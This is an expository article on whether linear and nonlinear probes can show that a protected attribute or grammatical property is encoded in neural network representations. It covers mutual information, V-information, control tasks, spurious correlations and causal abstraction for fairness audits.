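# Whether linear probes can show that a protected attribute is encoded in a representation

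## Representations, probes and two meanings of "encoded"

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out whether those vectors carry information about some property of the input. In fairness research, the property is usually a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age that, under law or policy, should not drive a decision. The network is normally trained for another task, such as predicting the next word or finding disease in an X-ray. If a probe can still identify from the vectors which patients are women, researchers commonly write that the network "encodes" sex.

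"Encoded" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the vectors and the attribute are statistically dependent, so that some procedure, however complex, could guess the attribute from the vectors better than chance. It can also mean that a specified, usually simple, kind of classifier can do this. A linear probe that succeeds on new data is evidence for both claims, but a failure is mainly evidence about linear probes, since a more complex classifier might still succeed.

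### Training and testing a probe

At each layer, a network turns its input into a vector, often of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the representation, or embedding, R. For simplicity, the protected attribute Z takes only the values 0 and 1.

Probing starts with a set of inputs for which the researcher knows Z. The researcher runs each input through the network once and stores the vector R from the chosen layer. The network stays frozen, which means that its weights do not change during probing, so training the probe cannot add anything to the vectors. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe the usual arrangement: one set of examples for fitting the probe and a separate set for measuring how well it does. Their probes take a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, add a constant and convert the result into probabilities. For a two-valued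 attribute this is logistic regression:

score = w·R + b

probability that Z = 1: 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b that make the log-loss small. The log-loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigned to the true value of Z. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.9 gives 0.15 bits, and 0.1, a confident mistake, gives 3.3 bits. An MLP probe also has at least one hidden layer before the final score, which lets it combine coordinates nonlinearly.

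The separate test set matters because the vectors are so long. A linear classifier with 768 inputs can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 300 examples, even a random one. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) simulated 300 vectors of 768 coordinates in two groups with no difference between them. A naive estimate put the groups 3.24 standard deviations apart, and estimating on separate halves of the data reduced this to 0.50. Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the split. Hai and Li build their sentences from templates and keep all sentences with the same context together, since a probe might otherwise score well by recognising contexts from its training data.

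Chance level depends on the measure. If 70% of the people in a test set are men, a probe that always answers "man" is 70% accurate, so accuracy is hard to interpret without the size of the larger group. AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with Z = 1 than to one with Z = 0, and it equals 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect ranking, whatever the group sizes.

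A measured AUROC still varies from sample to sample. For a fixed probe and an attribute unrelated to its scores, Hai and Li give the exact variance as (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of test examples in the two groups. With 50 people in each group, the standard deviation is 0.058, so an AUROC of 0.55 is unremarkable. With 1,000 in each group, it is 0.013, and the same AUROC is strong evidence of a real signal. The formula underestimates the variation in cross-validation, where every example appears in the test set at some point. When Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, the standard deviation was 1.20 to 1.31 times the formula's value, so they multiply the formula's standard deviation by 1.4 when deciding whether a result counts as a detection.

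### Presence as mutual information

Information theory makes the first meaning of "encoded" exact. The entropy of the attribute, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the vector. It is 1 bit when the two groups are equally large and about 0.47 bits when one of them makes up 90% of the population. The conditional entropy H(Z|R) is the average uncertainty that remains for an observer who sees R and knows the true probability of each value of Z given R. Mutual information is the difference:

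I(R;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R)

The mutual information I(R;Z) between a representation R and a protected attribute Z is zero exactly when the two are independent. The attribute is *present* in the representation when I(R;Z) is above zero, however hard it is to extract.

Nobody can compute I(R;Z) directly for a real network, because nobody knows the true probabilities p(z|r) across hundreds of dimensions. A probe supplies a substitute, q(z|r). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that the substitute errs in a known direction. They split the probe's expected log-loss into two parts:

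expected log-loss of q = H(Z|R) + E[KL(p(·|R) ‖ q(·|R))]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The log-loss therefore cannot fall below H(Z|R), and it follows that

I(R;Z) ≥ H(Z) − expected log-loss of q

If a balanced attribute has entropy H(Z) = 1 bit and a probe's expected log-loss on new examples is 0.6 bits, the representation carries at least 0.4 bits about the attribute. It may carry more, because some of the 0.6 bits could come from a poor probe rather than real uncertainty about the attribute.

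An experiment estimates the expected loss from a finite test set. Suppose the set has 1,000 people and their individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The standard error of the mean is then 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016 bits, and a 95% interval around the estimate of 0.4 bits runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.43. This calculation assumes that the test examples are independent. If they were 1,000 scans from only 200 patients, they would contain less evidence than scans from 1,000 different patients, and the interval should be wider. If the balance between the groups is also estimated, H(Z) adds further error.

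Many studies report accuracy but not log-loss. For a balanced two-valued attribute, if a probe's true accuracy is a, the mutual information is at least 1 − h(a) bits, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1−a) log₂(1−a). This follows from Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to entropy. An accuracy of 80% guarantees about 0.28 bits. A true AUROC other than 0.5 also rules out independence, though it does not by itself give a figure in bits. Accuracy and AUROC are useful because log-loss penalizes overconfidence. A probe can rank people well and still have a log-loss above H(Z), which makes the log-loss bound negative and uninformative.

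The derivation holds for any kind of classifier q. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound. Many researchers prefer simple probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that when a probe can approximate any function, a positive result may be due more to the probe's power than to the representation. The two positions concern different questions, namely whether the information is present and how it is arranged. A powerful probe cannot create a statistical dependence that R lacks, so its success on held-out data is good evidence that the information is present. It is poor evidence that the network has arranged the information in any convenient way, because the probe may have rearranged it.

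### Accessibility as V-information

In language models, presence is an easy condition to meet. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers, the standard architecture for text generation, map different prompts to different final vectors with probability one. The proof covers random starting weights followed by any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also searched about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector in any model they tested. A final vector therefore determines its prompt, and I(R;Z) equals the mutual information between Z and the prompt itself. If the wording of a prompt hints at the writer's sex, the vector contains that hint.

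Recovering the prompt from the vectors takes computation. Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm rebuilds a prompt one token at a time (a token is a word or piece of a word). At each position it tries candidate tokens, runs the model on each and keeps the one whose vector matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT needs the network and the vectors from every position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also finds that GPT-2's hidden states allow only one correct answer, but that computing it efficiently is difficult.

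Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails on such a model, missing information is not the reason. This is right only for information that the prompt contained. If the prompt has no clue to the writer's sex, the vector has none either, and a probe that finds nothing is correct. The theorem does not cover image models, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave as an open problem.

Pimentel and colleagues had already used a similar argument to question what probing could reveal about the language model BERT. If BERT gives every sentence its own vectors, those vectors hold exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. Giving each sentence its own arbitrary integer would preserve the same information, but BERT's vectors are plainly more useful because the information is easier to extract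 from them.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer who may use only a fixed set of predictors, the predictive family V, rather than one with unlimited computation. Each predictor f takes either a vector or a blank, ∅, and returns probabilities for the values of Z. The family must satisfy one condition, called optional ignorance. If any predictor in the family can return a given set of probabilities, the family must contain a predictor that returns those probabilities for every input, including the blank. This means the observer can always ignore the vector. Logistic regression meets the condition because setting every weight to zero leaves only the constant term.

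The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected log-loss that the family can reach, and V-information is the gain from seeing the vector:

H_V(Z|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Z|R)]

H_V(Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Z|∅)]

I_V(R→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|R)

Here inf is the infimum, the lowest value that members of the family reach or approach. The attribute is *accessible* to V when I_V(R→Z) is above zero, and linearly accessible when this holds for a family V of linear probes.

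If V contains every possible predictor, I_V(R→Z) equals Shannon's mutual information, I(R;Z). As before, the expected log-loss of any f is H(Z|R) plus a KL divergence, which is zero when f returns the true probabilities. V contains this f, so H_V(Z|R) = H(Z|R). The same reasoning gives H_V(Z) = H(Z), and subtracting the first equation from the second gives I_V(R→Z) = I(R;Z).

Smaller families can only do worse at prediction. V-information is never negative, and it is zero when R and Z are independent. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, write the definition out for a protected attribute and note that for log-linear models, which include logistic regression, H_V(Z) is just the entropy of the labels. For any linear probe q this puts the quantities in order:

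H(Z) − expected log-loss of q ≤ I_V(R→Z) ≤ I(R;Z)

A large value on the left forces the other two up. A value of zero on the left places no ceiling on them.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues bound the error in an estimate of I_V made by fitting the family to n examples. If all log-probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most four times the family's Rademacher complexity plus 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). Rademacher complexity measures how well members of the family can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A richer family therefore needs more data. But the estimate applies only to the chosen family, as their fairness experiments show.

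Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between presence and accessibility with an intercepted message encrypted with RSA, a public-key cipher. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic. But for a family of ordinary language-processing models, the plain text contains plenty of usable information and the encrypted text almost none.

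Decryption therefore raises V-information, but it cannot raise mutual information, because I(t(R);Z) ≤ I(R;Z) for any function t (the data-processing inequality). *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this idea to a wider theory of what observers with limited computing power can learn from data, and lists "information cannot be increased by deterministic transformations" among the apparent paradoxes of the classical view.

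For a neural network, this means that a later layer can hold no more information about a person's sex than the earlier layer from which the network computed it, yet a linear probe may read sex from the later layer much more easily. Information can also become harder for a linear probe to read in a later layer. Hewitt and colleagues measured how much linearly usable information about grammatical relations each layer of the language model ELMo offered beyond plain word embeddings. They found 0.99 bits at the first contextual layer and 0.81 at the second.

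### Two coordinates that defeat a linear probe

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information and low usable information. A very small example takes both to their extremes. Let R consist of two independent coordinates, R₁ and R₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z be 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. The four cases are equally likely:

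| R₁ | R₂ | Z | Linear score | R₁R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ + b | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −w₁ − w₂ + b | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | w₁ − w₂ + b | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −w₁ + w₂ + b | −1 |

The vector R determines Z, so H(Z|R) = 0. Half of the cases have Z = 1, so H(Z) = 1 bit. The mutual information is therefore also 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued attribute.

The linear V-information is zero. To see why, define the margin of a case as its score when Z = 1 and minus its score when Z = 0. Logistic regression does well on cases with large positive margins. Adding the four margins gives

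(w₁ + w₂ + b) + (−w₁ − w₂ + b) − (w₁ − w₂ + b) − (−w₁ + w₂ + b) = 0

whatever the weights and the constant. The average margin of every linear probe is therefore zero. Log-loss is a convex function of the margin, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss is at least the loss at a margin of zero, which is 1 bit. Setting all weights to zero reaches exactly that. The best linear probe is a coin toss, H_V(Z|R) = 1 and I_V(R→Z) = 0. The two groups also have the same average vector, (0, 0), which is the feature that a later theorem about linear erasure turns into a general condition.

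Adding the product R₁R₂ as a third coordinate lets a linear probe predict the attribute. The product is +1 when the first two coordinates are equal and −1 when they differ. A logistic regression with a weight of 5 on the product has a log-loss of about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The added coordinate therefore raises linear V-information from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information stays at 1 bit. An MLP probe does not need the extra coordinate, because two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value of R₁ + R₂, which is 2 when the coordinates are equal and 0 when they differ.

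The result depends on the choice of log-loss. The rule "answer 1 if R₁ + R₂ is greater than 1" applies a threshold to a linear score and is right in three cases out of four, which is well above chance. The score does not improve log-loss because its margins are 1, 1, 1 and −3, so three cases are slightly on the right side of the threshold and the fourth is far on the wrong side. AUROC also shows no improvement over chance, since it equals 0.5 for every choice of weights when ties count as one half. A report that an attribute is "not linearly decodable" should therefore name its measure.

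The linear accessibility of an attribute depends on the population as well as the representation. For an example with a real attribute, suppose a vector records whether a married person's spouse is a woman (R₁ = +1) and whether the marriage is between two people of the same sex (R₂ = +1). The person is a woman exactly when R₁ = R₂. In a dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations, a logistic regression on these two coordinates does no better than chance at predicting the person's sex. In a population where 98% of marriages are between a man and a woman, it can reach 98% accuracy by predicting the opposite of the spouse's sex, even though the vectors mean the same thing in both datasets.

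Ravfogel and colleagues use the same geometry to show that a downstream classifier can recover an attribute that a linear probe cannot. The points form one cluster in each quadrant of a plane, and opposite quadrants share a value of Z, so the quadrant determines Z. A log-linear classifier with four output classes can learn to predict the quadrant, because each quadrant lies in a different direction from the origin. The classifier's scores are linear, but choosing the largest of the four is a nonlinear step, which allows Z to be recovered.

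Even if a model stores a feature linearly, a linear probe may not be able to recover it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng divide the linear representation hypothesis, the view that language models store features linearly in their layers, into two claims. The first is that the network embeds features linearly in its activations, and the second is that a linear decoder can recover them. Classical results on compressed sensing show that when only k of m possible features are active at a time, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough if the decoder can be nonlinear.

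### Other reasons for a failed probe

A linear probe tests two hypotheses together, that a representation contains certain information and that the information is in a format a linear decoder can read. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation, illustrates this with the retina. Retinal signals contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them further before a linear decoder could read that identity. If a decoder fails, the two hypotheses are not both true, but the information may still be there in another form.

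A probe can also fail because there is too little data or because many of the texts don't mention the attribute. Hai and Li describe an auditor who tests a language model for gender information. On pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", her probe has an AUROC of 1.0. On a realistic collection of texts in which about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same probe on the same model scores 0.70. On a hundred sentences with even fewer demographic markers, it scores 0.55.

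The drop to around 0.7 can occur without any change in the model. Suppose the probe ranks a pair of sentences correctly whenever at least one contains a marker, and guesses when neither does. If 30% of sentences have markers, the probe ranks 51% of pairs correctly and guesses on the other 49%, which gives 0.51 + 0.49/2, or about 0.755. In Hai and Li's model no classifier, linear or not, can beat this figure, because unmarked sentences contain no information about the attribute. In the two-coordinate example, by contrast, a better classifier recovers everything.

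Sample size explains the 0.55. Hai and Li derive that an audit needs about (2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(sα))² test examples, where α is the share of texts with a marker, s is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, and z₁ and z₂ are normal quantiles that set the rates of false alarms and misses. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detection and groups one standard deviation apart, the audit needs about 2,600 examples if 10% of the texts have markers and about 290 if 30% do. Hai and Li recommend that auditors with too few examples describe a null result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

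### Whether the network uses the attribute

Presence and accessibility describe how vectors relate to labels, not what the network does with those vectors. The attribute is *used* when changing the information about it in R changes the network's output. This is a causal claim, and it often matters most for fairness, since a hiring model whose vectors contain information about applicants' sex treats nobody differently because of that information if it doesn't use it.

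Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish information that is "usable" from information that is "actually used", and note that linear decoding can measure only whether it is usable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only part of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. The paper proposes intervening by removing or altering the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

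The two-coordinate example shows that probing can mislead in either direction about whether a network uses an attribute. Suppose the network's output is R₁. Flipping R₂ changes Z but not the output, so the network does not use Z. Adding R₁R₂ to the representation as a third coordinate would let a linear probe read Z perfectly, but the network still would not use it. Now suppose the output is the absolute value of R₁ + R₂. The output then changes whenever Z does and depends on nothing else, yet a linear probe on R predicts Z no better than chance. In a real network, the layers that follow a representation are mostly nonlinear, so they can use information that a linear probe of the same vector would miss.

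## Grammar in language models: what a successful probe shows

Researchers first argued over what a successful probe proves when they studied grammar. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) from the vectors of language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019. Much of it used ELMo and BERT, which give a word a different vector in each sentence, so that "love" has one vector as a noun and another as a verb. The probes were very accurate. Researchers agreed that a sentence contains information about its own grammar, but they disputed what the probes' accuracy revealed about the network.

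### Control tasks and selectivity

Many English words almost always have the same part of speech. If a probe can identify a word from its vector and memorise its tag from the training data, it will score well even if the network has learned nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can score by memorising in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

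They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. Every occurrence of the word then received that tag, so "cat" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. They trained the probe on these random labels in the same way as on the real ones.

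It matters that the random draw is per word. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences. With one tag per word type, a probe can succeed on new sentences, but only for words that it met in training. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are Hewitt and Liang's results, in percent, for ELMo's first contextual layer:

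| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with an MLP adds 0.1 points of accuracy on real grammar and 21.6 points on made-up labels. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real task and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorises a good deal, since its 71.2% accuracy on the made-up labels is far above what guessing would achieve.

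On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, Hewitt and Liang's MLP reached 92.3% accuracy and their bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) reached 89.0%. The MLP's selectivity was −0.7, meaning it did slightly better on the random labels than on the grammar. But MLPs tuned for selectivity could still beat the bilinear probe, which Hewitt and Liang took as a sign that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

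Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). A probe on an untrained network that took ELMo's basic word vectors as input scored 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6. By accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer barely improves on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that probes on the untrained network rely on word identity, which is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to use other information.

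ELMo's vectors contain the made-up tags in the sense of mutual information. A vector that identifies its word also determines the word's random tag, so the control accuracy of 92.8% reflects a real statistical dependence. But ELMo cannot have learned a feature for these tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after its training had ended. The control task therefore shows that a property can be present in the vectors, and a probe can predict it well, even though the network does not represent it in any interesting sense.

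### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning the task. If probing estimates mutual information, the two descriptions are equivalent, and a probe that memorises well gives a tighter estimate. They also proved that we can know whether a model like BERT encodes the property before training a probe.

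Let S be a sentence and Z any property of it, such as the part of speech of its third word. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain more information about Z than the sentence does:

I(S;Z) ≥ I(BERT(S);Z)

The next step needs an assumption, which is that BERT never gives the same vector to two different sentences, or to two positions in a sentence. In that case a function BERT⁻¹ exists that recovers the sentence from the vectors. Applying the inequality to this function gives

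I(BERT(S);Z) ≥ I(BERT⁻¹(BERT(S));Z) = I(S;Z)

Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. Pimentel and colleagues assume that different sentences always get different vectors. They argue that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence would have probability zero. This argument ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved the assumption, known as injectivity, for text-generating transformers, a class that does not include BERT.

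The proof does not depend on grammar or on what BERT learned. It also applies to a network with random weights, as long as the network maps different inputs to different vectors. For such networks, whether an attribute is present depends on the texts and the people who wrote them. Testing for an attribute reveals something about the network only if the network may have discarded part of its input, for instance by compressing an image into one short vector, or if someone has edited the vectors to remove the attribute.

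Pimentel and colleagues therefore measured how much more a probe could get from BERT than from a simpler representation. They call a function c that reduces the vector to something simpler a control function. Their main one replaces BERT's vector with a fastText embedding, a fixed vector for each word that ignores the sentence. The gain is

gain = I(R;Z) − I(c(R);Z) = H(Z|c(R)) − H(Z|R)

For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 MLP probes of varying size, chose the one with the lowest log-loss on validation data and measured its loss on a test set. In English, the entropy of the part-of-speech tags was 3.61 bits. With fastText, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained, and with BERT, 0.23. BERT's gain over fastText was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the tags' entropy. For the labels of grammatical relations between words, the gain was 0.55 bits, or 12%, the largest share in any of the 11 languages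 studied. Most of what probes can recover about these properties from BERT's vectors is already available from the words alone.

For parts of speech, BERT showed a measured gain over fastText in only five of the 11 languages. In Turkish the measured gain was −0.13 bits. Under the uniqueness assumption, the true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word and therefore the fastText vector too. Sampling error aside, the BERT probe, which was the best of 50 nonlinear probes, must have missed at least 0.13 bits more of the information in its vectors than the fastText probe did.

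### Memorising, random networks and limited data

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

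This objection also applies to protected attributes. Suppose a probe identifies applicants' first names from a hiring model's vectors and has learned from its training data which names usually belong to women. The vectors do disclose sex in this way, and an auditor who is worried about disclosure should count it. But the probe's success is weak evidence that the network itself groups applicants by sex, because the link between name and sex came from the probe.

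The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's MLP often labelled proper names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural, a mistake the linear probe made less often. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate clues about plurals and proper names, so its labels reflected a distinction that the network did not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the way to avoid misleading errors is to use a better probe, since the more accurate probes make fewer errors overall.

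Another weakness of control tasks is that control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can identify a word from its representation. Hewitt and Liang had designed the tasks so that only the probe could learn the random labels. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the same control task on GPT-2 with its trained weights and again after randomising them. Control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for an MLP probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for logistic regression.

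Li and colleagues compared these probes with their own method, which trains a short prefix that gets GPT-2 itself to name the part of speech. The method was 94.3% accurate on trained GPT-2. With random weights its accuracy was only 13.1%, barely more than always giving the most common tag, while the MLP probe still reached 47.9%. By this control, the prefix method learns the least on its own. But it had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for logistic regression. Because these two standard controls gave opposite rankings for the prefix method, a selectivity figure means little without the name of the representation and a comparison with random weights.

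Hewitt, with other colleagues, later responded to the mutual-information view by measuring usable information instead. Pimentel moved in a similar direction. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) acknowledge that the 2020 argument considered only the limit of unlimited data, in which a probe can match the true probabilities. They replace mutual information with Bayesian mutual information, which is defined for a learner who has prior beliefs and has seen N labelled examples. It equals the learner's expected log-loss without the vector minus the expected log-loss with the vector.

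Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity can be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate this with two independent variables that a learner wrongly believes to be related, a belief that only more data can correct. In the two-valued case, the learner initially believes they match with probability 2/3. Its surprisal is 1 bit per guess if it ignores the vector. If it uses the vector, its surprisal is −log₂(2/3) bits half the time and −log₂(1/3) bits the other half, or 1.085 bits on average, so the information is −0.085 bits.

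The data-processing inequality also fails for this learner, so a network can make information about grammar more available by processing a sentence. Under suitable conditions, as N grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner's models include the true one, and V-information if they do not. In Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments, BERT's long vectors were worse than no vectors at all when labelled data was very scarce. The 2020 theorem still holds, but both camps now agree that a trained network's vectors are worth studying because of how easily information can be extracted from them.

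### Probes that read a correlated feature

A probe can also succeed by using something other than the property it is meant to detect. This is expected when a correlated feature improves the probe's accuracy, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can happen even when the feature does not improve accuracy.

The theorem assumes conditions that should favour a clean probe, meaning one that uses only the part of the representation that depends on the attribute. That part is separate from the part that depends on the network's main task, and a linear classifier can predict the attribute perfectly from it alone. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Logistic regression approaches this solution on separable data if training continues long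 enough. The trained probe will still give the task features some weight if a linear function of those features also separates the attribute's two values on the few points nearest the clean probe's boundary.

A dataset with four points shows why. Suppose a vector has one coordinate for sex and one for profession:

| Sex coordinate | Profession coordinate | Person | Distance from boundary, sex only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
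|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | woman | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | man | 1 | 1.41 |
| +3 | −1 | woman | 3 | 1.41 |
| −3 | +1 | man | 3 | 1.41 |

The sign of the sex coordinate identifies everyone correctly. The profession coordinate has the same sign in two cases and the opposite sign in the other two, so on its own it predicts sex no better than chance. But the signs match in the two cases nearest the boundary, and a probe that weights both coordinates equally increases the smallest distance to the boundary from 1 to 1.41, the maximum for any linear probe. This probe would misclassify a woman at (+1, −2) as a man, although her sex coordinate is unambiguous.

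Kumar and colleagues also tested probes for an attribute that has no feature of its own. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "nobody" or "never". This task did not require the classifier to represent negation. They then trained a linear probe to detect negation on datasets with different values of κ, the share of examples where the negation and contradiction labels agree. The probe was right about half the time at κ = 0.5, where the two labels are unrelated, and its accuracy rose as κ increased.

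The evidence that negation was missing from these vectors is imperfect, because a linear probe that performs at chance does not rule out a nonlinear encoding. The rise in accuracy is easier to interpret. Kumar and colleagues had changed the probe's dataset but not how the network was trained, so the higher scores were not evidence of a feature for negation.

Suppose the protected attribute is sex, and a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and engineers, where 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the engineers are men. A vector that records only profession lets a probe guess sex with 80% accuracy. In this population the vector carries 0.28 bits about sex, and anyone who obtains it can make the same guess. "R carries information about Z" is therefore true and may matter for privacy or discrimination, but it is a different claim from "the model has a feature for Z". Under Kumar and colleagues'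 definition, a feature derives from an attribute if changing the attribute in the input changes the feature. The profession vector does not meet this definition, because a nurse's vector would be the same whether the nurse was a man or a woman.

Kumar and colleagues suggest testing the probe on cases where the usual correlation breaks, here male nurses and female engineers. The spuriousness score is |1 − A/A*|, where A is the probe's accuracy on these cases and A* is the accuracy on the same cases of a probe trained on people from a single profession. Such a probe could not have learned the correlation. The probe that reads only profession misclassifies every male nurse and female engineer, so A is 0 and the score is 1. The check requires labels for the correlated feature, so it cannot detect a correlate that nobody recorded.

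### Maps that can find any algorithm

Researchers can also test a representation by intervening on it. If changing part of the representation changes the output as predicted, the network appears to use that part. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this inference, too, depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In one task, the network completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm computes one intermediate variable, whether the name that comes first in the sentence is also the giver's, and uses it to pick the other name.

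An alignment map φ converts the network's vector into new coordinates, some of which should hold this variable. The experimenter runs the network on two sentences, copies those coordinates from one into the other, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the network's output then matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. Researchers train φ to make the outputs match as closely as possible, then test it on new pairs. They usually restrict φ to linear maps.

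Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction the test is empty, because a suitable φ exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer keeps different inputs apart.
- Every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

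If the vector identifies the input, φ can in effect compute what the algorithm would do, and φ⁻¹ can turn the result into a vector that produces the answer. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. With nonlinear maps, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The largest of these models began to solve the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave almost perfect results at every stage. Results with linear maps followed the model's ability more closely and were nearly perfect only at the end of training.

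Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, but one who allows every map can find any algorithm in any network. A demanding test set helps somewhat. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the nonlinear map failed on the test set, so it had not found a general rule for the task.

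Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a model with an extra neuron that has no effect on the output. An alignment map can still select a direction halfway between this neuron and a direction that the model uses, merging the two into one apparent feature.

This could mislead a fairness audit. Suppose the first coordinate records sex and the output is the sign of the second coordinate alone. Two applicants have the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1), so both get a positive output. If the auditor copies the diagonal component, which is the average of the two coordinates, from the second applicant to the first, both of the first applicant's coordinates fall by 3. The vector becomes (0, −2) and the output turns negative. The model's output seems to depend on sex, although the coordinate that records sex has no effect on it.

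### Answering a failed linear probe with a stronger one

Suppose a linear probe fails to detect sex in a hiring model's vectors, and an auditor tries larger and larger MLP probes until one succeeds. If that probe also succeeds on new applicants, this is evidence that the vectors carry information about sex, despite Sutter and colleagues' result. Their result concerns alignment maps, which write vectors back into the network and so can help produce the outputs that determine their scores, whereas a probe only reads vectors. The auditor should choose among the probes on one set of applicants and test the chosen probe on another, because the best score from many attempts is partly due to luck.

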